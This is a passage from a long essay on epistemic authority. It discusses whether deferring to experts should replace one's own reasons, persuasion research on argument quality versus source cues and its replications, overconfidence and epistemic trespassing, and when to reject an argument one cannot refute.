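2. A hearer who always adopts the authority's belief will be right as often as the authority.
3. A hearer who weighs their own view against the authority's will sometimes end up disagreeing with the authority.
4. When they disagree, the authority is right more often than the hearer.
5. Weighing the two views therefore makes the hearer less accurate than simply adopting the authority's belief.
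6. So a hearer who wants the truth should let the authority's belief replace their own reasons.

Suppose an authority answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a hearer answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the authority will be right on 27 of those. If the hearer kept their own view on a random half of the disagreements and deferred on the rest, they would get 80 questions right, instead of the 90 they would get by always deferring.

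The fourth step is true on average, but it may be false for particular questions that the hearer can recognise. Jäger recounts how the philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully calculated that he should fly at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and wouldn't say why. Bocheński obeyed, but he may have had good reasons that the instructor had never considered. A hearer who departs from the authority only when they have such reasons could do better than the authority.

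Christoph Jäger also describes a reply by Constantin and Grundmann, who defend pre-emption. They argue that if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it, the layperson's eyes are at least as good a method as the astronomer's calculations, so the question falls outside the astronomer's authority. Jäger objects that a layperson who did see the comet would be using the same method, so the astronomer would also lose authority over the question when the prediction succeeded. Another problem is that hearers would have to work out, question by question, whether their own method was as good as the authority's, which is much of the weighing that pre-emption was meant to spare them.

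Even when the hearer has no special information, their own reasons should affect how confident they are. In the 100-question example, suppose yes and no were equally likely to begin with. A hearer who combined the two views correctly would always give the authority's answer, but the authority is right in 95% of the cases where they agree and only 79% of those where they disagree. A hearer who had replaced their own reasons with the authority's view would be 90% sure in both. This difference could matter to a patient deciding whether to get a second opinion before an operation. According to Jäger, Katherine Dormandy makes the related point that the authority's belief together with an independent reason supports a claim better than that belief alone.

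Defenders of pre-emption answer that the authority has usually considered the hearer's reasons already, so the hearer would be counting them twice. This is right when the authority has included those reasons, weighed them properly and given an exact probability, but authorities rarely do all three for laypeople. Suppose a doctor knows a patient's family history, weighs it correctly, and says there is a 90% chance that a lump is harmless. The patient should not lower that figure because of the family history, since it is already included. But if the doctor says only that the lump is probably harmless, a patient with a worrying family history should be a little less sure than one without, because "probably" covers a range of probabilities and theirs may be nearer the bottom of it.

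The philosopher Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but thinks the track-record argument overlooks that a hearer who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement. In the example, suspending judgement on the 34 disagreements would avoid 7 false beliefs but miss 27 true ones. This would be worthwhile only if a false belief were about four times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that authorities can suspend judgement too, and that a hearer who also follows them in this will still have the better record. She grants that a person who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

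### An authority who says something monstrous

Suppose a religious leader whom a believer has trusted for years announces that it is permissible to kill a peaceful minority. The believer has strong moral reasons to reject this, but if the leader's belief replaces those reasons, the believer has no grounds left for objecting. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has raised this kind of objection, and Thomas Grundmann tries to answer it in *Preemptive Authority* (2021).

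Lackey rejects pre-emption altogether. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she argues that neither always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own with them is a good general policy. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence for the hearer to weigh with everything else the hearer knows.

Zagzebski answers that people can stop treating someone as an authority. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop trusting the doctor about medicine. But only the doctor's advice has changed, so the patient must be judging the doctor by its content. It is hard to see how the patient could do this after replacing all of their own reasons about medicine with the doctor's advice.

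Grundmann's more careful answer is that laypeople can use reasons from outside the authority's field. They can notice that other authorities disagree, that the authority has made a logical mistake, or that the claim implies something false about another subject. This works well for the pills, because anyone can calculate that 4,000 a day means one every 22 seconds, day and night, and see without medical knowledge that it can't be done.

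It works less well for the religious leader. Lackey describes communities of terrorists or white supremacists in which people choose their authorities by the standards they grew up with. Those authorities may all agree and make no logical errors, so Grundmann's checks may not reveal a problem. Jäger replies that racist leaders are not authorities if an authority must actually know more than the hearer. He admits that this does not help the people who have chosen them.

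Lackey raises another objection in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), about experts who abuse their position. A doctor might, for example, assault a patient and call it treatment. The patient's sense that something is wrong may be their best protection, but a patient who follows pre-emption would set it aside and accept the doctor's word.

These cases make unrestricted pre-emption hard to accept. But a rule that let hearers reject any claim they found outrageous would allow the king of Siam's mistake, since he found ice outrageous. Grundmann therefore refuses to let outrageousness count on its own. The probability models in the last section suggest a compromise, in which an incredible claim lowers trust in the source depending on how incredible the claim is and how strong the trust was. Hearers can follow this approach only if they keep using their own reasons.

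### Authorities who should explain

Jäger's own objection, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), is that pre-emption is a "Hobbesian approach" that leaves hearers unable to give their own considerations their proper place. Good teachers usually want pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, not to abandon those reasons and adopt the teacher's view. Some teachers are what Jäger calls Socratic authorities. Like Plato's Socrates, who claimed not to know the answers himself, they can help people examine their beliefs without offering a verdict to defer to.

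Zagzebski has a partial reply, because she says that replacing reasons does not mean ignoring them. In the children's arithmetic problem about the stamp dealer, a pupil who calculates that the dealer made €10 can accept, for now, the teacher's word that he made €20. The pupil then stops relying on the calculation but can still study it to understand where it went wrong.

Critics doubt that people can do this. A pupil who still finds the first calculation convincing may be unable to stop relying on it just by deciding to. Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs investigation. Pre-emption also seems a step backwards when the pupil's reasons were good. If the pupil had correctly calculated €20 and the teacher agreed, the pupil would have to stop basing the answer on a sound calculation and rely on the teacher's say-so instead.

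In *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), Sarah Wright argues that pre-emption would encourage authorities to treat their own beliefs as replacing everybody else's reasons, which would make them closed-minded. This does not clearly follow, since an authority can still learn from the reasons of a layperson who defers. But the layperson has to mention those reasons, and may not bother after setting them aside.

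Croce argues in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* that both Zagzebski and Jäger misdescribe epistemic authority, because different kinds of authority need different abilities. A virologist may be the right person to defer to about a virus but be bad at explaining it, while a schoolteacher may explain it well but not be the right person to defer to.

Keren also argues for pre-emption from the nature of trust. He says that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, and that a hearer who still weighs their own reasons has not lowered it. Jäger replies that a person can lower their guard without dropping it completely. Sperber and colleagues offer a comparison that supports Jäger, although they were not discussing pre-emption. People walk through crowded streets without fearing a collision, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing. Sperber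 and colleagues conclude that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and that people could not trust one another without vigilance.

### Whether a judgement replaces the evidence behind it

A similar question arises about a person's own judgement. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, imagines a rational person who studies some evidence and concludes that a claim is true. Other people could treat her conclusion as evidence for the claim, but if she adds it to her original evidence, she seems to count that evidence twice. She could avoid this by giving her conclusion no extra weight, or by letting it replace the evidence, just as a detective who knows that a suspect was at the scene no longer needs the fingerprints that showed it. Weatherson thinks that several philosophers assume, without saying so, that the conclusion replaces the evidence, and that this assumption is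 mistaken.

In an example by David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. They have been equally reliable in the past, but this time one gets $42 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the friend who got $42 should become about equally confident in the two answers. In Weatherson's version the bill is $70, so each share is $35 plus $7, or $42. Weatherson argues that if she can still use these figures, the two friends' judgements cancel out and the arithmetic still supports $42. The two answers are equally supported only if her judgement has replaced the figures as evidence.

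Weatherson's most forceful objection to replacement is that it leads to a regress. Once the first friend has replaced the figures with the fact that she judged the answer to be $42, she must judge what that fact supports. This new judgement should then replace the old one, a third should replace the second, and so on, until she has no evidence left. One could stop the regress by allowing replacement only once, but Weatherson sees no good reason to allow it the first time and forbid it afterwards.

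He also describes Helen, a doctor twelve hours into her shift. She thinks a drug would probably help a patient, but wants further tests because it could do harm. She knows that doctors this far into a shift are usually too cautious. Weatherson says that if her judgement had replaced the medical evidence, she should correct for that caution and prescribe the drug at once, which would be terrible practice. This case is less convincing, because a doctor may have a duty to run the tests even if she is right to be more confident. Weatherson himself separates belief from action in this way when discussing a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours.

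His arguments count against replacing evidence with a judgement, but they don't show that the friend in the restaurant should ignore the disagreement. She can see that the figures give $42, but the other friend presumably thinks she can see that they give $45. The table about Arthur applies here too. Someone who almost never makes mistakes in simple sums can stay with $42, but someone who often does should recalculate.

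### Experiments that vary both routes

Experiments can show whether a source still matters once people have an argument, though not how people ought to combine arguments with trust. In the Linda experiments by Claidière and colleagues, an argument and the experimenters' word together persuaded 78% of people, which is more than either persuaded alone and slightly more than the roughly 70% expected if the two had worked independently. The experimenters' word therefore still mattered, even though the proof is short enough to check completely. This doesn't refute the equation, because many readers had misjudged or misunderstood the argument, and an authority should still matter to them.

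Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) varied both the content of an argument and the reliability of its source. They started from probability theory's prediction that content and source should multiply each other's effects instead of adding up. To see why, suppose a hearer is undecided about a claim and a source reports evidence for it. Strong evidence would turn up 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Weak evidence would turn up 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. A reliable source reports what really happened, and an unreliable one reports such evidence half the time regardless of what happened.

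| Probability of the claim after the report | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearer 90% sure that the source is reliable | 85% | 65% |
| Hearer 10% sure that the source is reliable | 54% | 52% |

Better evidence adds about 20 percentage points when the hearer trusts the source and about 2 when they don't. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found the multiplying pattern that the theory predicts. They varied both the evidence and the source, so they could test whether each changed the effect of the other. But a reader who is told about evidence has to take the source's word for it, so the result applies to arguments that depend on the source for a premise. It doesn't show that people would discount a distrusted source's proof if they could check it themselves.

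Castelain and colleagues (2016) had young Maya children choose between the testimony of a powerful speaker and that of a less powerful one who gave reasons. The children tended to side with the speaker who gave reasons, which suggests that even young children don't simply believe whoever is in charge. However, a powerful person may know no more than anyone else, so the children might still have preferred an expert to a speaker who gave reasons. Their choices also show only which cue was stronger. To find out whether power still had some influence, researchers would have to compare children's responses to the same reasons from a powerful speaker and a less powerful one.

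Sacha Altay and Camille Lakhlifi (2020) studied both routes at two French science festivals. They held 10- to 30-minute discussions about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food with small groups of volunteers. The discussion leaders described the scientific consensus, explained how scientists rank different kinds of evidence, went through studies and examples of misinformation, and answered questions. Participants rated the safety of GM food and the benefits of vaccines before and after each discussion.

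| Average rating (higher is closer to the scientific consensus) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GM food, Strasbourg (103 people, scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Vaccines, Strasbourg | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| GM food, Paris (72 people, scale of 1 to 6) | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Vaccines, Paris | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Opinions about GM food changed a great deal for such a short conversation. They had more room to change than opinions about vaccines, and the groups spent most of their time discussing GM food. But the study had no comparison group, and it can't show whether the change lasted, because participants gave their second ratings straight after the discussion. Some may also have been trying to please the leaders, though in Strasbourg they put their answers in a ballot box anonymously.

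In Paris, people who trusted scientists more at the start did not change their minds more. Trust may still have mattered. Participants' trust in scientists already averaged about 80%, so there were probably few distrustful people to compare them with. The discussion did not detectably raise that trust, but it may have changed what participants thought scientists had found.

Altay and Lakhlifi say that their design can't separate the effect of the consensus from that of the arguments. The leaders also mixed the two in what they said. They told participants that they were not experts but trusted scientists because of the strict rules scientists follow, and they urged participants to look up the facts instead of taking their word. Listeners can judge the argument about strict rules for themselves, but it concludes that they should trust scientists. To measure the contribution of each route,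 researchers would need some groups that heard only about the consensus, some that discussed only the evidence, and others that had both or neither.

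## What decides which route a person takes

The leaders of Altay and Lakhlifi's festival discussions mixed arguments with appeals to scientists, so the results can't show which changed people's minds. Social psychologists had begun varying arguments and sources separately decades earlier. They found that people sometimes responded mostly to the quality of the arguments and sometimes mostly to who was making them, depending on how much the issue mattered to them and how well they could think about it.

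### Two models of persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain this pattern. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments for a claim. People take the central route if they change their minds because they thought carefully about the arguments. They take the peripheral route if they rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or good looks, to form an opinion without much thought about the issue. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and people in between do some of both.

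To take the central route, a person must be motivated and able to think about the arguments. People are more motivated when the outcome affects them, or when they enjoy thinking. Ability depends partly on circumstances, such as whether the person is distracted. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, describe an earlier experiment in which distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so. Distracted listeners apparently missed the flaws in the weak arguments and the merits of the strong ones.

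Ability also depends on what a person already knows. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, gave people a message that contradicted their opinions. Those who could recall relevant information seemed to use it to criticise the message, and they changed their minds very little. Those who could recall less relied more on outside cues and were more easily persuaded. Similarly, the more knowledgeable half of Yaniv's participants gave little weight to distant advice. But one-sided knowledge also makes it easy to criticise a message, so a person who resists an argument hasn't necessarily judged it well.

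Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people examine all the information they think is relevant. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken puts more emphasis on how people can do both at once. For instance, someone who knows an expert wrote an article may read its arguments more favourably, or may find them so bad that the author's expertise stops mattering.

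Both models assume that people usually want accurate opinions but have limited time and attention. Someone who examined every advertisement, headline and rumour would have time for little else. Relying on a cue can therefore be sensible, particularly when little depends on the answer.

### The proposed examination

In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), people who expected to discuss the topic of a message at a later session were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likeability made no difference. People who expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by the speaker's likeability and not by the number of arguments. The first group may have treated the number of arguments as a cue, since a listener can notice that there are six without thinking about any of them, so the experiment is weaker evidence for two routes than it appears.

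Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, avoided this problem by varying the quality of the arguments while keeping their number at eight. They told 145 University of Missouri students that the university was considering policy changes, and asked them to rate the broadcast quality of a recorded proposal. The recording gave arguments for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject before graduating.

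The researchers varied three things:

- **Involvement.** Half the students learned that the changes would take effect the following year, and half that they would take effect in ten years, when the students would have left.
- **Source.** The proposal supposedly came either from a commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school. The same man read every version.
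- **Arguments.** Strong versions used statistics and other data, such as evidence that these examinations had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. Weak versions relied more on opinion and anecdote. In one, a friend of the author had taken such an examination and now had a prestigious academic job.

Another 18 students gave their views without hearing a recording. The table shows the average attitude to the examination in standardised units, where higher numbers are more favourable.

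| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |
| No recording | −0.18 | −0.18 |

When the examination might affect them, students were about 1.1 units more favourable after strong arguments than after weak ones, and only about 0.1 more favourable when the source was an expert. When the examination was ten years away, the difference was about 0.3 for strong arguments and about 0.7 for an expert source.

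Students who would have to take the examination remembered no more of the arguments than those who would not, so they had not simply listened better. Petty and colleagues think they evaluated the arguments more thoroughly, which fits the finding that how much students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed.

The evidence about the source is weaker than the evidence about the arguments. Each of the eight groups had only about 18 students. Expertise mattered more when involvement was low, but this result was barely statistically significant. The expert source did not detectably raise uninvolved students' attitudes above those of students who heard no recording, so some of the difference between the two sources may come from students reacting against a proposal by schoolchildren.

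Students also judged the source by the arguments. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when he was described as an expert and 5.7 when he was not, but at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The quality of the arguments affected his apparent expertise more than his credentials did. This resembles the two-way relationship between content and trust in Bovens and Hartmann's model. An experimenter who improves an argument may also make its source seem more expert.

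The pattern found with university policy also appears in advertising. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students magazine advertisements in which either sports celebrities or ordinary people endorsed a product. Argument quality had more effect on students who were more involved with the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who were less involved.

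### Whether there are really two processes

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson think that both routes are the same process. In their example, Dr Smith, a noted environmental specialist, argues that household appliances should not use freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener might reason as follows:

1. If something thins the ozone layer, it should be prohibited.
2. Freon thins the ozone layer.
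3. So freon should be prohibited.

Another listener might use a different premise:

1. If an expert gives an opinion, it is correct.
2. Dr Smith is an expert and thinks that freon should be prohibited.
3. So freon should be prohibited.

Both listeners use a rule they already believe to infer a conclusion from evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson compare the difference between the two cases to the difference between a tablet and a caplet of the same painkiller. One pill may contain a larger dose than another, but both forms work in the same way.

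Kruglanski and Thompson attribute the experimental results to how difficult the information was to process. In the examination study, a student could take in "Princeton professor" at once but had to follow eight arguments to judge their quality. Unmotivated people, they argue, rely on whatever takes less effort. If a researcher instead provided a long, complicated description of the source's career and one simple argument, motivated people should make more use of the source than unmotivated people. Kruglanski and Thompson report new data that fit this explanation. They also cite a 1988 study in which some people paid more attention to a source's expertise when the issue was personally relevant, the opposite of the Missouri result.

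*Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion* defends the elaboration likelihood model against the single-process account. It argues that the newer account explains nothing that the elaboration likelihood model cannot, and that distinguishing two processes helps explain when and how attitudes change. Petty and Cacioppo had already accepted that cues could be complex, and that the same fact could be a cue in some circumstances and an argument in others. For example, an attractive person in an advertisement for a beauty product might be a pleasant distraction or evidence that the product works.

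These concessions make the older model harder to refute, but they also bring it closer to Kruglanski and Thompson's. Both sides can agree that effort matters and that people can reason about a source. The remaining dispute is over whether thinking a lot differs in kind from thinking a little. One reason to think it does is that attitudes formed by the central route seem to last longer. In a 1985 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, only the involved students' attitudes persisted over 10 to 14 days. But the strong arguments in that study always came from the prestigious source and the weak ones from the other, so it can't show whether the difference came from thinking about the arguments or about the source.

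### Effort and trust are separate

The argument and trust routes differ in whether a person's acceptance depends on the argument or on trust in the source. A person can take either route carefully or carelessly, so this distinction is separate from the one between the central and peripheral routes, which is about how much thought a person gives to the arguments.

A patient who needs an operation may compare surgeons' results, ask whether a surgeon earns more by operating, and get a second opinion. If the patient then accepts the surgeon's advice without understanding the medical reasons, the patient has taken the trust route, but only after a great deal of thought. Another patient may accept the same advice because the surgeon has a confident manner. People can also accept arguments carelessly. The distracted listeners who found weak arguments persuasive may well have been responding to the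 reasons, but they judged them badly.

Some peripheral cues involve neither argument nor trust in the source. For example, psychologists have changed people's attitudes by giving them food while they read a message.

The examination study shows only that greater involvement led students to rely on arguments they could judge. They knew what examinations were like and could see that one friend's career was weak evidence. A patient with a serious illness is at least as involved, but may be unable to judge a dispute about chemotherapy. The patient may instead take more care in choosing a doctor.

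Motivation can also make people less fair. Petty and Cacioppo accept that when an issue touches a person's central values, the person may stop thinking about the message or think about it in a biased way. Chaiken distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to defend an existing opinion or make a good impression. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. Someone who cares deeply about an issue may therefore study an argument closely to find fault with it.

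### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

If motivation makes people weigh arguments more carefully, people who enjoy thinking should be more sensitive to argument quality. Psychologists call this enjoyment "need for cognition" and measure it with a questionnaire. In a 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, students read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive examinations. Students generally rated the strong arguments more highly, but the difference was larger among those with a high need for cognition.

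*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), a project that retested ten psychological effects, repeated this study at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. The analysis covered 2,365 people. The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the effect explains, after setting aside the variation explained by the other effects.

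| Effect on ratings of the arguments | 1983 study | *Many Labs 3* |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments compared with weak ones | 0.59 | 0.033 |
| Extra effect of argument quality on people who enjoy thinking | 0.17 | 0.00005 |

People still preferred the strong arguments, though by much less than in the original study. This preference was no longer stronger among people who enjoyed thinking.

The theory could still be right if the study failed to detect a real effect. To save time, the researchers measured need for cognition with only six questions, which were less reliable than the original 34. They acknowledge that this would shrink the effect but doubt that it could remove it in such a large sample. Their strong and weak arguments may also have been too similar for anyone's motivation to matter much. But the effect was no larger at the sites where argument quality made more difference, and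 if anything it was smaller.

Luttrell, Petty and Xu then revised the procedure and found the original pattern again. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) tested the revised procedure with 1,219 people at nine sites. People who enjoyed thinking were more sensitive to argument quality, but the effect was about an eighth of the size reported in 1983. The researchers could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one in *Many Labs 3*, but they recommend the revised one for future studies.

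Need for cognition probably makes people somewhat more sensitive to the quality of arguments, but far less than the 1983 study suggested. These experiments don't directly test the Missouri result, because they did not vary the source and they measured a personality trait instead of changing how much the issue mattered to people. But the Missouri study was similarly small and used similar materials, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of its effects either.

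### When a clash sends readers to the source

In the persuasion experiments, researchers changed how much people cared about an issue. A claim that conflicts with something a person has read or believes can also make them pay attention to its source. The king of Siam seems to have thought little about the ambassador's honesty until the ambassador mentioned ice.

People can notice that a claim conflicts with what they know without trying to. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites experiments in which people read more slowly when a claim contradicted their knowledge, even when their task required them to ignore the contradiction. This supports the idea that checking plausibility is part of ordinary understanding. But readers can only detect conflicts with what they already know, and they may not act on the conflicts they notice.

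Stadtler and Bromme (2014) describe what readers can do when they find that scientific texts conflict. They may ignore the conflict, or explain it away by deciding that the texts are about different things. If they try to resolve it, they can judge what is true by comparing the claims with their own knowledge and the evidence, or decide whom to believe by comparing the sources' expertise and motives. Readers who know little about the subject can do little to evaluate the evidence, so they have more reason to compare the sources.

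Braasch and Bråten (2017) similarly propose that conflicting claims lead readers to pay attention to who made them. In the experiments behind their model, people read short news stories with two sources, and they paid more attention to the sources and remembered them better when the two disagreed. This makes sense, because readers can combine compatible accounts and forget where each came from, but they can keep track of incompatible ones by remembering that one came from a doctor and the other from a salesman.

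In those stories, the sources disagreed with each other, whereas the ambassador disagreed with the king's own experience. Wertgen and Richter (2020) came closer to the king's situation. They had people read statements that varied in how plausible they were, given what the readers already knew, and in how credible their sources were. The credibility of the source changed how readers processed implausible statements. So readers can consider the source while they are still judging the content, as they should according to the probability models.

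Paying attention to a source is only the first step in the trust route, because a reader who looks up an author may then decide to believe the claim or find a reason to dismiss it. The reading experiments mostly help explain when people begin to ask whom to trust, and provide less evidence about whether they choose well.

### Feeling able to judge

People who can't judge an argument have reason to consider its source, but they must first realise that they can't judge it. Felt competence, a person's own sense of being able to judge an argument, may differ from their actual ability. Someone who feels competent may see no need for an expert.

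Felt competence also differs from being sure of an answer. Most people who got the Linda puzzle wrong were very confident in their answer, but many of them still accepted a good argument against it. They correctly felt able to judge the argument. The same feeling does harm when a person has missed something the argument depends on.

The way an argument is written can create this feeling. Scharrer and colleagues (2017) asked laypeople to read real scientific articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement. Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. Their research also suggests that people feel less need to consult an expert after reading something easy to understand.

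Agreeing with a clear article is not a mistake in itself. The article may be accurate, and people can hardly weigh an argument they don't understand. The trouble is that a popular article is often easy because the writer has left out the methods, the exceptions and the studies that found something else. Readers then understand everything on the page, but they lack what they would need to judge whether it is true. (A fluent explanation by an AI system could have the same effect.)

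People also overestimate how well they understand familiar things, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) call the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as a zip, a cylinder lock and a flush toilet, and then to write a detailed, step-by-step account of how some of these devices worked. After trying to write one, people rated their understanding lower.

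The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures and the plots of films. People can quickly tell whether they know the capital of Brazil, because they either think of a name or don't. But someone who knows that a toilet has a tank, a handle and a float may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together, and few people ever have to explain how a toilet works.

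This suggests a simple way for people to test whether they are as competent as they feel. Before rejecting a specialist's view of how a vaccine works, they can try to write down each step of the process. If they get stuck at the second step, they have reason to doubt their ability to judge the specialist's argument. The test works less well for people who have memorised a wrong explanation, since they can write it down easily.

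### People who oppose a scientific consensus

Light and colleagues (2022) compared how well people thought they understood disputed scientific issues, including genetically modified food, vaccination and evolution, with how they did on a test of scientific knowledge. Overall, the people most strongly opposed to the scientific consensus scored lowest on the test but rated their own understanding highest. The researchers found a similar pattern for attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and to measures such as wearing masks.

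A comparison of this kind can't tell us whether overconfidence causes opposition to the scientific consensus. It could, because people who think they understand an issue see less reason to defer to scientists. But someone who rejects the consensus for religious or political reasons may read a lot of material that supports their view and come to feel well informed. Overconfidence and opposition could also reinforce each other.

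These results conflict less than they appear to with Levy's claim that many people who reject the consensus are no less informed than most people who accept it. The difference is an average, so many opponents could still be well informed and many supporters badly informed. Levy is also right that most people who accept evolution do so because they trust biologists. But the findings suggest that opponents may differ from supporters in more than whom they trust, because some may think they don't need to trust anyone on the question.

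If so, giving them more arguments could make things worse. A simplified explanation of vaccine safety might persuade some readers, but it might also strengthen their belief that they can settle the matter themselves. They would then be just as ready to judge a simplified explanation of why vaccines are dangerous.

### Experts outside their field

Knowing a lot about one subject can make people overconfident about another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for when experts judge questions outside their expertise. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found that these doses did not help cancer patients.

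Pauling had good reasons to trust his judgement in general. He had often been right about difficult scientific questions when others were wrong, and he knew far more about the chemistry of vitamin C than most doctors. But testing a treatment requires knowing how to choose comparable patients and how to separate its effect from the ordinary course of the disease. Someone can be skilled in chemistry without knowing how to do this, and that skill may make the missing knowledge harder to notice.

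Experts may also get less correction than other people when they go wrong outside their field. Laypeople who know that Pauling was a great scientist may trust him about cancer too, even though he earned his reputation on other questions, because they can't tell where his competence ends.

Experts sometimes have good reason to leave their own fields, because many important questions belong to several fields at once. A decision about closing schools in an epidemic involves virology, education and economics, and no specialist is expert in all of them. Outsiders can also notice mistakes that specialists share. Francis Crick trained as a physicist before he helped to discover the structure of DNA, but he spent years learning the relevant biology and worked with people who knew it better. Ballantyne mainly advises experts to be less confident when they cross into another field, which still leaves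 them free to ask questions, learn and collaborate.

### Felt and actual competence together

A person may or may not feel able to judge an argument, and may be right or wrong about that. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Can judge the argument | Cannot judge the argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels able to judge it** | Someone who has worked through both possibilities in the Linda puzzle | Pauling assessing vitamin C as a treatment for cancer |
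| **Does not feel able to judge it** | A nurse who sees that a prescribed dose is ten times too high, but assumes that the doctor must have a reason | Hardwig hearing from a physicist that quarks are fundamental particles |

Someone who has solved the Linda puzzle can safely rely on the argument. Hardwig knows he can't safely judge the physicist's argument for himself, so he checks the physicist's credentials instead. Both have chosen a suitable route, although Hardwig could still trust a physicist who is wrong.

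People who overrate their ability, as Pauling did, may accept a bad argument because they miss its flaw, or reject a good one because they think they have found an error, when a specialist could explain in a sentence why it isn't one. In both cases they are likely to ignore the experts who could have corrected them.

The nurse makes the opposite mistake by deferring when she has a good reason not to. She doesn't need to know as much as the doctor to recognise a misplaced decimal point. Her silence also deprives the doctor of information the doctor would presumably want. This mistake is easy to overlook in discussions of people who reject expert opinion, but advice to trust experts more would make it more common. The nurse could ask the doctor to confirm the dose, which would let her use her own judgement without assuming it is better than the doctor's.

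People can also misjudge their ability to choose a source. A man who admits that he knows nothing about medicine may still be certain that he can spot an honest doctor, and so follow a charming fraud. He knows he can't judge the medical argument, but judging a doctor's honesty also takes skill, and he may lack that too.

Pauling's confidence may have felt much like the confidence of someone who has understood the Linda puzzle. A person who wants to know whether they understand an argument or only feel sure of it needs evidence besides their confidence. They can try to explain the argument without looking at it, or describe how a specialist who disagrees would reply. If they can't think of any reply, and many specialists do disagree, they probably haven't understood the question yet.

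## When to refuse an argument one cannot refute

A person can study an argument carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and still be right to reject its conclusion. Schoolchildren sometimes see a short "proof" that 1 = 2, which starts with two equal, nonzero numbers, $a$ and $b$.

1. $a = b$
2. Multiply both sides by $a$: $a^2 = ab$
3. Subtract $b^2$ from both sides: $a^2 - b^2 = ab - b^2$
4. Factorise both sides: $(a+b)(a-b) = b(a-b)$
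5. Divide both sides by $a-b$: $a+b = b$
6. Replace $a$ with $b$: $2b = b$
7. Divide both sides by $b$: $2 = 1$

The mistake is in step 5, which divides by $a-b$, and $a-b$ is zero. A novice may accept every step, but should be sure that one of them is wrong even before finding it, because the fact that 1 and 2 are different numbers is far more certain than the novice's ability to spot an illegal move in algebra. The novice can even locate the mistake without knowing the rule, by setting $a$ and $b$ to 1. Step 4 then becomes 0 = 0, and step 5 becomes 2 = 1.

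### Moore's response

Bertrand Russell argued from four assumptions that people can't know for certain even simple things, such as that there is a pencil in front of them. The philosopher G. E. Moore replied that he was more certain of knowing about the pencil than of any of the four assumptions. A person can reject the conclusion of a valid argument by rejecting one of its premises, as Moore did. As Fantl notes in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Moore was "inclined to think" that Russell was wrong to deny that analogy and induction can give certain knowledge, but his reply didn't depend on knowing which premise was false.

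Moore's general response is to reject an argument when the denial of its conclusion is more credible than at least one of its premises. But a stubborn person can always claim that this condition is met. The king of Siam, for example, was more certain that water stays liquid than that the ambassador was honest.

In a 2005 passage that Fantl quotes, Thomas Kelly proposed that people who can't find a flaw in an argument should ask what best explains their failure. The argument may have no flaw, or they may not be good enough to find it. If their own limitations are the better explanation, they should keep their belief. Kelly calls this an unusually modest kind of dogmatism, because it comes from a low opinion of one's own abilities. Whether to keep the belief therefore depends partly on a person's skill. It would be unsurprising for a novice to miss the mistake in the seven steps above, but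 very strange for a mathematician to miss it.

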